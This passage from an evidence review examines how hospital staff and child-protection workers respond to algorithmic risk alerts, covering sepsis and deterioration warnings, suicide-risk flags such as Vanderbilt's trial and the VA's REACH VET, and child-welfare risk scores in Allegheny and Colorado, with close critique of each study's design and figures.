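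The pop-up offered several reasons for not treating the patient, but "already being treated" was not among them, and about a third of the 67 asked for it to be added. A doctor who had recognised sepsis and started antibiotics an hour earlier might close the alert, which would look like a missed case in an override log.

### The source of the 13% figure

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. The essay cites *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) for this figure, but the main text of that paper does not contain it. The paper compares six general deterioration scores at Yale New Haven Health and does not include the Epic Sepsis Model.

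The figure seems to come from a November 2024 webinar talk by Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health and a co-author of the paper. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) reports from the talk that the Epic model fired more than 140,000 times across the health system in the first ten months of 2023, and that staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts. That would leave about 122,000 unacknowledged.

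The 13% figure deserves less weight than a published study because it comes from AgileMD's summary of a customer's talk about a competing product. AgileMD makes eCART, a rival score that Yale had adopted. Sepsis Alliance's *Evaluation and Implementation of AI Powered Solutions for Sepsis* (2024) lists the company as the webinar's sponsor. The moderator, Dana Edelson, is AgileMD's co-founder and the first author of the paper, in which eCART performed best. These ties don't make the figure wrong, and Yale was in a position to know it.

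The recap also does not define "acknowledged". If it means clicking a button, a nurse who read the alert and went straight to the patient would count as having ignored it. Mirugwe attributes the low rate to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. Staff may also have judged, often correctly, that they already knew the information in the alert.

According to the recap, nurses completed a sepsis screen or recorded how worried they were for more than 90% of patients with raised eCART scores. This figure counts patients, while the Epic figure counts alerts, so a patient who sets off ten alerts counts once for eCART and ten times for the Epic model. Yale also tracked whether staff completed the eCART steps, so some of the difference may be due to that supervision rather than to a better score.

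### Muting repeated alerts

The simplest remedy for too many alerts is to silence them. The University of Michigan paused all of the Epic model's sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported receiving too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Other hospitals silence alerts selectively. *Alert to Action* reports that Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, showed interruptive sepsis alerts only for patients in its two highest risk categories. At Duke, a deterioration system pages staff about a patient and then snoozes that patient's alerts for six hours, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute.

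Tuttle and colleagues tested how muting might affect the second version of Epic's sepsis model, using 31,951 hospital stays from three Boston-area hospitals in 2024. The model ran silently, so clinicians never saw its scores.

The researchers first evaluated the model in the usual way, using one score per hospital stay. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours beforehand. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was an excellent 0.86. But this method relies on knowing when sepsis began, which ward staff can't know in advance. It also ignores false alarms earlier in the stays of patients who later developed sepsis.

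They then judged the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would experience them. Each hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. When they also muted a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance.

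Muting did so much damage because patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off false alerts earlier. If an alert fires at 6 a.m. and the patient develops sepsis at 3 p.m., the alert counts as false because sepsis began more than eight hours later. The mute then blocks further alerts until 2 p.m., leaving only one hour for a correct one. If the patient's score had stayed low until noon, an alert at that point would not have been muted and would have counted as correct.

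The effect on real patients could be much smaller. Staff who examine a patient at 6 a.m. may watch that patient more closely all day, so an alert that counts as false in the analysis could still help. The researchers also muted every alert automatically, whereas many hospitals let clinicians choose which ones to mute. The unmuted result was already poor compared with other evaluations, one of which looked 12 hours ahead at four hospital systems and found hour-by-hour AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Even so, a hospital that mutes alerts for a fixed period should check whether it is losing the most timely ones.

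### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Clinicians at Johns Hopkins engaged much more with the institution's own sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Five Johns Hopkins hospitals used it between 2018 and 2020. When TREWS flagged a patient, it prompted a physician or another clinician with similar authority, such as a nurse practitioner, to evaluate the alert. The clinician could confirm that the patient seemed to have sepsis or dismiss the alert.

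Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those, or about 34% of all alerts. They were not approving everything, but this doesn't prove that they examined each patient carefully. The 89% is not directly comparable with the 13% at Yale because the two hospitals may have counted responses differently.

Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) presents the Johns Hopkins evaluation of the TREWS alert system, by Roy Adams and colleagues, as a welcome exception in a field of mostly retrospective studies. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, Adams and colleagues compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment, deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group, a relative reduction of about 19%. A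 companion analysis found that the median time to the first antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter when confirmation was prompt.

Nobody randomly assigned patients to prompt or late confirmation in this study, although Mirugwe calls it a trial. Clinicians probably confirmed alerts fastest when sepsis was obvious, and patients with confusing symptoms may be more likely to die for other reasons, such as a second serious illness. A well-staffed ward might also answer alerts quickly and give better care in general. In either case, patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly would do better even if the alert had no effect. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians hurried to confirm alerts for the patients who looked sickest.

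Adams and colleagues addressed this by adjusting for how patients presented and how ill they were. They also restricted the comparison to patients who had not yet received antibiotics when the alert fired, which removes many of the redundant alerts that inflated the Epic model's accuracy. The difference in deaths was larger, at 4.5 percentage points, among patients the system had also marked as high-risk, for whom a delay should matter most.

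This makes a real benefit more plausible, but adjustment can't correct for factors missing from the record, such as how experienced the doctor was or how busy the ward was that night. The comparison also left out patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so it could not measure the harm from false alerts, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Suchi Saria, who led the work, had a stake in the result because she founded a company that sells the technology.

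Prompt confirmation depends as much on the clinician as on the system. Even if prompt confirmation saves lives, the study does not show how many clinicians would have recognised sepsis just as quickly without TREWS. Answering that would require a comparison group of similar patients for whom the alert stayed off.

### Who receives the alert

At Johns Hopkins, alerts went to clinicians who could start treatment. Other hospitals have tried sending them to different people, with different results.

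The least demanding approach is a passive display that shows the risk and requires no response from staff. A randomised trial of such a display found no change in its primary outcome. Randomisation makes this a fairer test than most studies of ward alerts. The result does not show whether staff failed to look at the display, or looked at it and found nothing they needed to do. If the same staff treated both groups, the carry-over between cases that Wang and Baiocchi describe could have hidden a benefit.

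At Mount Sinai in New York, deterioration alerts went either to the patient's own team or directly to the rapid response team, depending on the predicted risk. Matthew Levin and colleagues reported the results in 2024 for 2,740 patients on four wards. On the comparison wards, the system generated alerts but did not send them. After adjustment, staff on the alert wards stepped up care 43% more often. About 7% of patients on the alert wards died in hospital or within 30 days, compared with 9.3% on the comparison wards.

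That is a large difference in deaths, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Whether staff received alerts depended on the ward where a patient was first admitted, and wards differ in their patients and staff. Before adjustment, staff stepped up care at nearly the same rate in both groups, so the adjusted difference depends heavily on the statistical model. The difference in deaths was only just statistically significant. The study also can't show whether it was better to alert the ward team or the response team, because the two teams received alerts about patients at different levels of risk.

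At Stanford's hospital, nurses and physicians reviewed a patient together after an alert from the Epic Deterioration Index, a general score that also comes with Epic's software. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied 9,938 patients on four general medical units and compared those whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below it. They reported that the intervention reduced the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

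This threshold comparison handles confounding better than the Mount Sinai study, but it covers only one hospital and only patients near the cut-off. The outcome is also hard to interpret because staff decide when to call the rapid response team. Once an alert has brought a nurse and a physician together, they may feel less need to call the team, even if the patient is just as sick. More escalation accompanied fewer deaths at Mount Sinai, while less escalation counted as the benefit at Stanford. A change in escalation is therefore weak evidence about whether patients did better unless the study also measures deaths or lasting harm.

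RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, sorted patients into green, yellow and red categories by their Epic Deterioration Index, after adjusting for oversensitivity. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* that red alerts, the most urgent, went automatically to the rapid response teams' mobile devices rather than to the bedside nurse or the attending doctor.

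Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports results for 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals. Among patients with scores above 60, the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% afterwards. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

The raw figures imply a drop in the odds of about 24%, so part of the improvement probably came from differences between the earlier and later patients. Adjustment removed some of this, but a before-and-after study has no comparison group to show what would have happened without the alerts. Staffing, treatment or record-keeping may have changed over the same period, and the hospital system was finishing its move to Epic's software around the time it developed the alerts.

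The researchers credit several factors besides the score. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* lists staff education, greater clinical awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic notifications as likely causes that worked together. In RWJBarnabas Health's announcement, one researcher described the benefit as "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". The paper, as quoted in NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, calls for research into which parts of the response teams' work help patients.

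Edelson and colleagues found that the Epic Deterioration Index was among the least accurate of the six scores they compared at Yale. At its high-risk threshold, 14.5% of its warnings were correct, and the median warning time was one hour. The National Early Warning Score, which staff can calculate without a computer, did better on both, at 19.1% and eight hours. Edelson's stake in eCART is less of a concern in this comparison because the National Early Warning Score is free to use.

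So two of the more encouraging results came from hospitals using a mediocre score. One explanation is that a trained team that visits patients can do good overall even when most visits are unnecessary, as long as a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted visit. Another is that the programmes made staff more alert in general, in which case a better or worse score might have produced much the same result.

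Comparing these studies can't show who should receive an alert, because they differ in their patients, scores, outcomes and designs. Randomising the recipient would be better. A trial listed by Syfrah does this by sending rule-based sepsis alerts to nurses, prescribing clinicians, both or neither, and measuring the time to treatment.

### Nurses and the pressure to comply

Requiring more responses will not help if the required response is wrong for the patient. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis. Her blood pressure was dangerously low. The hospital's protocol required Hart to give her a large dose of intravenous fluids right away.

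When Hart examined the patient, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were failing. He warned that the extra fluid could end up in her lungs. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

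Earlier accounts differ on the treatment. In The Nevadan's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened. Euronews (2025) carried the same report, so it does not independently confirm either version. In all the accounts, Hart objected and a senior colleague told him to follow the protocol. The hospital would not discuss the case but told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" its care teams' judgement.

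The alert may have been correct, because a patient with very low blood pressure could well have had sepsis. None of the accounts gives the final diagnosis. The danger came from the standard treatment that followed automatically. Doctors in the previous section could usually click to dismiss a warning they judged irrelevant, but Hart had to defy a supervisor, and the plan changed only on a physician's authority.

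Elven Mitchell, an intensive care and rapid response nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Mitchell said hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that care teams still make the decisions and that it tests and monitors its tools.

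If Mitchell's estimate is right, those alerts are far more precise than most of the sepsis alerts described above. Nurses can evidently resent even fairly accurate alerts when they have no say in which to answer first. A rule that staff must respond to every alert would produce an excellent response rate, but it would disadvantage patients who set off no alert and had to wait.

At UC Davis Health, also in California, nurses on a bone marrow transplant unit tried BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs and raised alerts when they changed. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said the alerts were vague and often unhelpful. She felt that managers treated nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. She also said nurses were already noticing the sickest patients faster than the device did. The hospital stopped using the device after a pilot of about a year,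 saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

These are a few nurses' recollections, some from union members involved in staffing disputes, and they can't show how common such pressure is. To find out, hospitals would need to record more than whether staff answered an alert. In Hart's case, a log of completed protocols would have counted the large dose of fluids as the correct response.

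## Suicide-risk flags in outpatient clinics

Staff can check a sepsis alert against vital signs and blood tests, but to check a suicide-risk flag, a clinician mostly has to ask the patient, who has often come about something else. Many clinics don't ask every patient about suicide, although 77% of people who die by suicide see a primary care provider in the year before. Some health systems therefore use a model to choose whom to ask. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of this approach.

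### The Vanderbilt trial

The trial took place in three neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from August 2022 to February 2023. People with some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, have a higher risk of suicide. When a patient checked in, a model used their diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details to estimate the probability of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. The estimate was 2% or more at 596 of the 7,732 visits (8%), and the record software randomly assigned each of those visits to a pop-up or a passive display.

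The pop-up opened at the start of the visit and let the clinician choose to screen the patient with a standard questionnaire or another method. Clinicians could dismiss it, and it didn't block their work as the hard stop at the University of Pennsylvania did. The passive display was a line in the patient's side panel that read "elevated suicide risk score". Hovering over it opened the same window. The pop-up group also had this line, so the groups differed only in whether the window opened automatically or clinicians had to open it themselves.

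| | Pop-up | Passive display | Year before, no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | – |
| Notes contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

Walsh and colleagues had expected clinicians to screen 20% of patients with the pop-up and 5% with the display. With the pop-up, clinicians screened about twice the expected share. Walsh and colleagues reported that the screening rate was 18 times higher with the pop-up than with the display, but 18 is the odds ratio. The rate was about 11 times higher.

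Clinicians documented assessments only half as often with the passive display as they had a year earlier with no flag. Chance would not easily explain a difference this large. The same clinicians saw pop-ups for some patients, so they may have come to take the lack of a pop-up as a sign that a patient was fine.

The two periods may also not be fully comparable. The researchers identified the earlier assessments using phrases from the trial's notes, so the counts may not match exactly. Many more visits qualified as high-risk in the earlier period, which suggests the mix of patients had changed.

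If clinicians did relax when no pop-up appeared, comparing the two groups exaggerates the pop-up's benefit. The pop-up produced about one extra documented assessment for every seven times it appeared, compared with the year before.

### Choosing to screen and documenting it

When clinicians chose to screen after a pop-up, their notes contained an assessment in 63 of 121 cases. With the passive display, the notes contained one in 11 of 12 cases. Twelve is a small number, but the difference makes sense. A clinician who hovers over an unobtrusive line is already interested in it, whereas even clinicians who don't intend to ask about suicide have to answer a pop-up.

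Some clinicians probably chose to screen just to clear the alert. They could have dismissed it, but choosing to screen may have felt safer in case the patient later came to harm. The researchers consulted the hospital's legal office about liability before the trial.

There are more innocent explanations. Some clinicians may have meant to screen the patient when the pop-up appeared at the start of the visit, then run out of time. Others may have asked about suicide without writing it down, or recorded the answer in the alert's comment box. Of the 40 comments across both groups, 32 concerned whether the clinician had screened the patient or whether the result was negative. Only 27 of the 40 came from the pop-up group, so even if every one of those described a screening missing from the notes, 31 would still be unaccounted for.

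Clinicians said they would conduct a risk assessment after 42% of the pop-ups, but Vanderbilt University Medical Center announced that the pop-ups led doctors to conduct assessments 42% of the time. The 22% figure is better evidence of what clinicians did, although it leaves out any unrecorded conversations.

### Whether clinicians were right to decline

Clinicians did not choose to screen after 168 of the 289 pop-ups (58%). Few gave a reason. Across both groups, clinicians wrote four comments saying the flag was inappropriate for the patient and two that mentioned postponing the screening.

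Declining to screen may often have been reasonable, because most of the flags were probably wrong. In earlier testing at Vanderbilt, one in 23 flagged patients later reported suicidal thoughts. The trial's registration entry, *Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide*, gives a figure of one in 271 for suicide attempts. If each screening takes five minutes, clinicians would spend about 23 hours to reach one patient who would go on to attempt suicide. That could easily be worth it, given the stakes, but a neurologist who knows a patient well might sensibly skip the questions.

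The flags may have been even less precise in these clinics. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts within 30 days among the trial's 561 patients. The hospital's records showed no attempts and no suicidal thoughts, although a rate of one in 23 would mean about 24 patients with such thoughts. Records miss attempts not treated at the hospital and thoughts nobody asks about, but the gap is still wide enough to suggest that the model overestimated the risk for neurology patients.

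Screening everyone would catch more people than screening only those whom the model flags. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) compared the Vanderbilt model with the questionnaire at 120,398 visits, mostly to emergency departments, hospital wards and surgical units. The top 5% of the model's scores included 17% of the visits followed by a suicide attempt within 30 days, with a precision of 0.6%. The questionnaire's highest risk category included 54% of those visits, with a precision of 3.8%, even though it covered fewer visits overall. Combining the two worked better than either alone at most cut-offs.

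The questionnaire probably has a smaller advantage in a neurology clinic, because some emergency patients with high scores had presumably come in for a suicidal crisis. Asking about suicidal thoughts also misses people. McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation on the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), notes that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on such a question. A flag that only prompts the clinician to ask does little for a patient who says no, unless the clinician also gives the score some weight.

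The trial can't show whether flags prevent suicide attempts, because it recorded no attempts in either group and every high-risk patient in it had a flag of some kind. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a trial in three health systems that would partly address this by comparing a suicide-risk model with usual care. Sites in a stepped-wedge trial start using the new system at different times, in random order, so those still waiting serve as the comparison.

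The Vanderbilt trial also could not test whether clinicians' responses weaken as they see more pop-ups, because its 71 clinicians received an average of about four each in six months. The physicians in the Singapore catheter study received about 57 each.

### REACH VET's monthly list

In 2017, the VA began a suicide-risk programme called Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment (REACH VET), which doesn't interrupt appointments. Every month, a model scores all patients who have used VA care in the past two years and lists the top 0.1% at each facility, or about 6,300 people nationwide.

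A coordinator at the facility opens the list on a dashboard, identifies the clinician who should act, and notifies them. The clinician reviews the veteran's care, considers changes such as adding a safety plan for coping with a crisis, and contacts the veteran. According to Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), these conversations have no script, but staff generally tell veterans that the VA has identified them as at elevated risk and ask what help they would like.

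McCarthy's presentation shows how often staff completed each step:

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician evaluated the veteran's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Staff tried to contact the veteran | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Contact succeeded, as a share of attempts | 74% | 71% | 89% |

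Responses rose as the programme went on. Coordinators handle the list as part of their job, they know roughly how long it will be, and the VA tracks whether staff complete each step. But staff document these steps in template notes, so a 99% rate shows that they filled in the notes, not how thoroughly they reviewed patients' care. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to engage veterans who didn't respond.

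### Fewer recorded attempts, but no measurable effect on deaths

It is difficult to measure what REACH VET achieves because the model tends to flag people at a bad time in their lives, and many would improve anyway. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, tried to remove this improvement from their estimate. They first measured how each outcome changed between the six months before a veteran was listed and the six months after. From this they subtracted the change among veterans just below the cut-off, whom the programme did not list. They then applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and subtracted the same difference for those years:

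effect = (listed − just below) with REACH VET − (listed − just below) before REACH VET.

While the programme was running, the share of veterans with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points among those listed and by 4 among those just below the cut-off. In the earlier period, it fell by 7 and 3 points. The difference between the two groups was therefore 6 points with the programme and 4 in the earlier period, which gives an estimated effect of a 2-percentage-point reduction.

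After adjustment for age and sex, the estimate grew to 5 points. Such a big change from a simple adjustment makes the size of the effect uncertain. The method also assumes that the groups did not differ in trend, but small differences remained. The extra attention may have led staff to record attempts they would otherwise have missed, in which case the true reduction would be larger. Listed veterans also completed more outpatient appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan.

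McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on deaths from suicide within six months. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no effect. Their two-year estimate was an 8% lower risk of suicide, but the data were consistent with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over one year would require about 1.4 million patients, so the programme could be saving some lives without any study being able to show it.

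REACH VET could not be preventing a large share of all VA suicides, however, because its list includes so few of the people who die. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, reconstructed the list for five months of 2018. On average, 3.4 of the 6,276 listed veterans died by suicide within 30 days, a precision of about 0.05%. Even a perfect list of that length would have had a precision below 3%, since only about 180 VA patients died by suicide each month. But preventing every suicide among listed veterans would have reduced that monthly total by only about 2%.

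The list was much better at finding people who would attempt suicide or die by it. Its precision for that combined outcome was 5.2%, and it included about one in seven cases. This fits the evaluation, which found fewer recorded attempts but no change in deaths. The programme was already running in 2018 and may have prevented some of the outcomes the model predicted, although Harris and colleagues think this made little difference.

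Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor who helped refine the original model, thinks the VA could choose a better group to contact. He told Government Executive that applying a different model to recently hospitalised veterans would identify three times as many people who go on to die by suicide, for the same money and effort.

The VA switched to a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025 after criticism of how the first version treated women. The Fuller Project's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 investigation, found that the original model gave preference to divorced and widowed men but to no group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both linked to suicide risk among female veterans. The new version includes both and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

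Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that researchers developed the new model using 650 predictors and data from more than seven million veterans, and that it identifies cases better than the old one. Better predictions should help coordinators reach more of the right people, but they aren't evidence that a call from a clinician prevents deaths. The list still covers only the top 0.1% of patients, so each woman the new predictors add displaces someone else.

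## Risk scores shown to child-protection workers

Child-protection workers have to decide what to do about every report they receive, with or without a risk score, whereas a doctor who dismisses a suicide-risk flag can carry on with the appointment. Reports usually come from a teacher, doctor or police officer who calls a hotline to say that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. Workers then either "screen in" the report and send an investigator to the family, or "screen it out", which usually means closing it.

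If workers wrongly close a report, a child may go on suffering abuse, but a needless investigation puts a family through an intrusive and often frightening experience. Agencies in the United States investigate about half of all reports and don't have the staff to visit everyone, so investigating one family can mean not investigating another. According to Grimon and Mills, most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

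### What the score predicts

Several counties now give workers a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicts how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years, and developers use removal as a stand-in for serious danger. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. About six in seven children with a score of 15 would therefore not be removed within two years, even though 15 looks high on a 20-point scale.

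The score is based on past records, mostly the family's earlier contact with child protection, and not on the new report. A child with no history can therefore get a very low score on the day a teacher reports a serious injury, and a family with a long history can get a very high score when the new complaint is trivial. Workers have both the records and the report, and their job is to combine them.

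These scores are only partly unrequested. The agency decides to produce them, but in most of the studies below, workers received no alert and had to open the score themselves.

### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. A call screener reviews the hotline report and the family's records, then runs the tool to see the score. The first version predicted both removal from home and another hotline report, and displayed the highest score for any child in the family. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, a "mandatory" flag appeared automatically, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the report.

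In December 2018, the county changed the tool to predict removal alone, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) explains that a high chance of another report could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

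Decisions moved towards the risk score once workers could see it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared 12,680 referrals (reports that may cover several children) from before the tool was introduced with 10,946 from afterwards. They left out referrals that the law requires the county to investigate. After the tool was introduced, workers investigated 77% of referrals that qualified for a mandatory flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. Workers did not always defer to the score, as they still closed 23% of the referrals in the highest-risk group.

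A fault in the system then created an unplanned test of whether workers could cope with wrong scores. Some database queries returned zero instead of the real count, so the calculation missed part of a family's history and the score was often too low. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019. Screeners didn't know about it, but they could see the correct records in the county's database.

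Fogliato and colleagues had both the score that screeners saw and the score that the tool should have shown. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. For example, if two referrals should both have scored 15, workers were more likely to investigate one displayed as 11 than one displayed as 15, the opposite of what they would have done if they had simply followed the screen. Investigations of referrals with scores that were too low also more often ended with the county offering the family services or reopening an old case, which suggests that they were justified.

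This evidence of corrective overrides is weaker than it looks because the fault did not affect families at random. It could only remove history from families that had some on record, so the scores that came out too low tended to belong to families with more on file. These families may have been at higher risk than others with the same correct score, and workers might have investigated them just as often, or more, if the score had been right. Most of the errors were also small, with only 10% of cases off by more than five points. The result does show that workers were using information other than the score, but not how many children the wrong scores put at risk.

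Workers may have coped less well with errors in the other direction. In 41 cases, the fault wrongly produced a mandatory flag. Workers investigated these families more often than similar families without a flag, and the investigations led to services less often. Neither difference was statistically significant by the researchers' standard, and 41 cases are too few to settle the matter. But a wrong flag could plausibly have more influence when workers need a supervisor's permission to close the report.

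The same researchers were more optimistic in an earlier paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). They reported that workers were less likely to follow wrong scores even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The later analysis uses regression to adjust for the type of allegation, the worker and the month, so its more cautious conclusion about mandatory flags is probably more reliable.

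### Newer workers and the score

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that workers coped well with the fault partly because many of them had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. If so, later recruits might do worse. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with Allegheny data from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, with junior screeners, who started after it arrived.

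The junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than the senior screeners' did. Senior screeners were far more likely to investigate, even when the score and the details of the case were the same. This general preference may explain some of the difference, because a worker who investigates most families will often disagree with low scores.

Closer alignment would be worrying if it meant that new workers had stopped examining cases. If they had, they should have been worse at handling the incorrect scores, but Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence of this. It is also possible that the senior workers were investigating too many families and that the newer workers' decisions were better. To find out, researchers would need to know what happened to the children in cases where the two groups would have decided differently.

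### The Colorado trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills's trial provides better evidence on whether a score helps children, because the researchers randomised access to it and used hospital records that the agency had no part in writing. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about six workers met each weekday morning. After someone read a report aloud, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. Looking it up was voluntary and managers did not monitor it, but the teams' notes record a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

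Children whose scores were available to workers went on to have 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 15 visits per 100 children compared with 21. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Visits for cancer and COVID-19, which a child-protection score should not affect, did not change, so it is less likely that families were simply avoiding hospitals for fear of another report.

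The hospital results cover only the 3,431 children reported in the first year of the trial. Grimon and Mills did not specify this group in their original plan. They chose it because children who joined later had only a few months of hospital records, and because the county gave workers everyone's scores once the trial ended. The choice is reasonable, and they report that the main results also hold for the full sample.

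Workers with access to the score seem to have investigated different children, but they did not investigate more children overall or more of the high-scoring ones. Investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Children whose reports the team closed also had less serious hospital histories afterwards, although this difference was only borderline significant.

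The improvement was most striking among children with the top score of 20 whose reports workers closed. These children later did much worse than average in the hospital records when workers could not see the score, but only slightly worse when workers could. Workers who saw the score still closed some reports about children with very high scores, but they seem to have become better at choosing which ones. Grimon and Mills calculate that requiring an investigation for every score of 20 would have increased investigations by a fifth, for a fairly modest further gain.

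### Whether the score redirected attention

It is surprising that the score helped if workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Grimon and Mills think the score summarized the family's history, so workers could focus more on what it did not cover, mainly the new report. Notes from the meetings give this some support. Teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate".

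These word counts are weak evidence. Grimon and Mills chose the words after automated searches of the notes found no patterns, and the increase in mentions of siblings and custody was not quite statistically significant. The time words include "past" and "previous", so the teams may have talked more about family history, which the score already covered. The screen also listed a score for every child in the household, and the note-taker usually copied them down, which alone could have produced more mentions of siblings.

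The results for complicated cases fit the account better. Nearly all the benefit came from cases where the notes showed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital. A summary of the family's history should help most in such cases. But these children also had more hospital visits when workers had no score, so there was more harm to prevent. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any score simply reminded workers to think about the family's past.

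The size of the effect is another reason for caution. There were about 6 fewer injury visits per 100 children. If the score led workers to investigate 10 of those 100 children in place of 10 others, the new investigations would have had to prevent more than one injury visit for every two children investigated. This is possible, because a small number of children account for much of the harm, and because the average child was the subject of more than two reports, which gave the score several chances to change a decision. Still, the true effect may well be smaller than 29%.

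### What workers said in Douglas County

Recordings from Douglas County, also in Colorado, show more directly how workers respond to a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 team meetings that covered 207 referrals. The county had recently introduced its own score, from 1 to 20, and was running a randomised trial in which only some teams could see it. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each referral. They reviewed the family's history, read the new report and reached an initial view, and those with access to the score were supposed to open it only after that.

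Workers readily accepted scores that matched their decisions, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw them question one. One team had already decided to close a report when they said that the low score "makes sense" and moved on.

Scores in the middle of the range frustrated workers, who had to choose between investigating and closing the report. One called a score of 12 "a very neutral number", and another called middling scores "useless". These scores were more informative than workers thought. An 8 seemed noncommittal to them, but children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal. The screen showed these percentages, yet workers talked only about the number from 1 to 20, as they also did in Grimon and Mills's trial.

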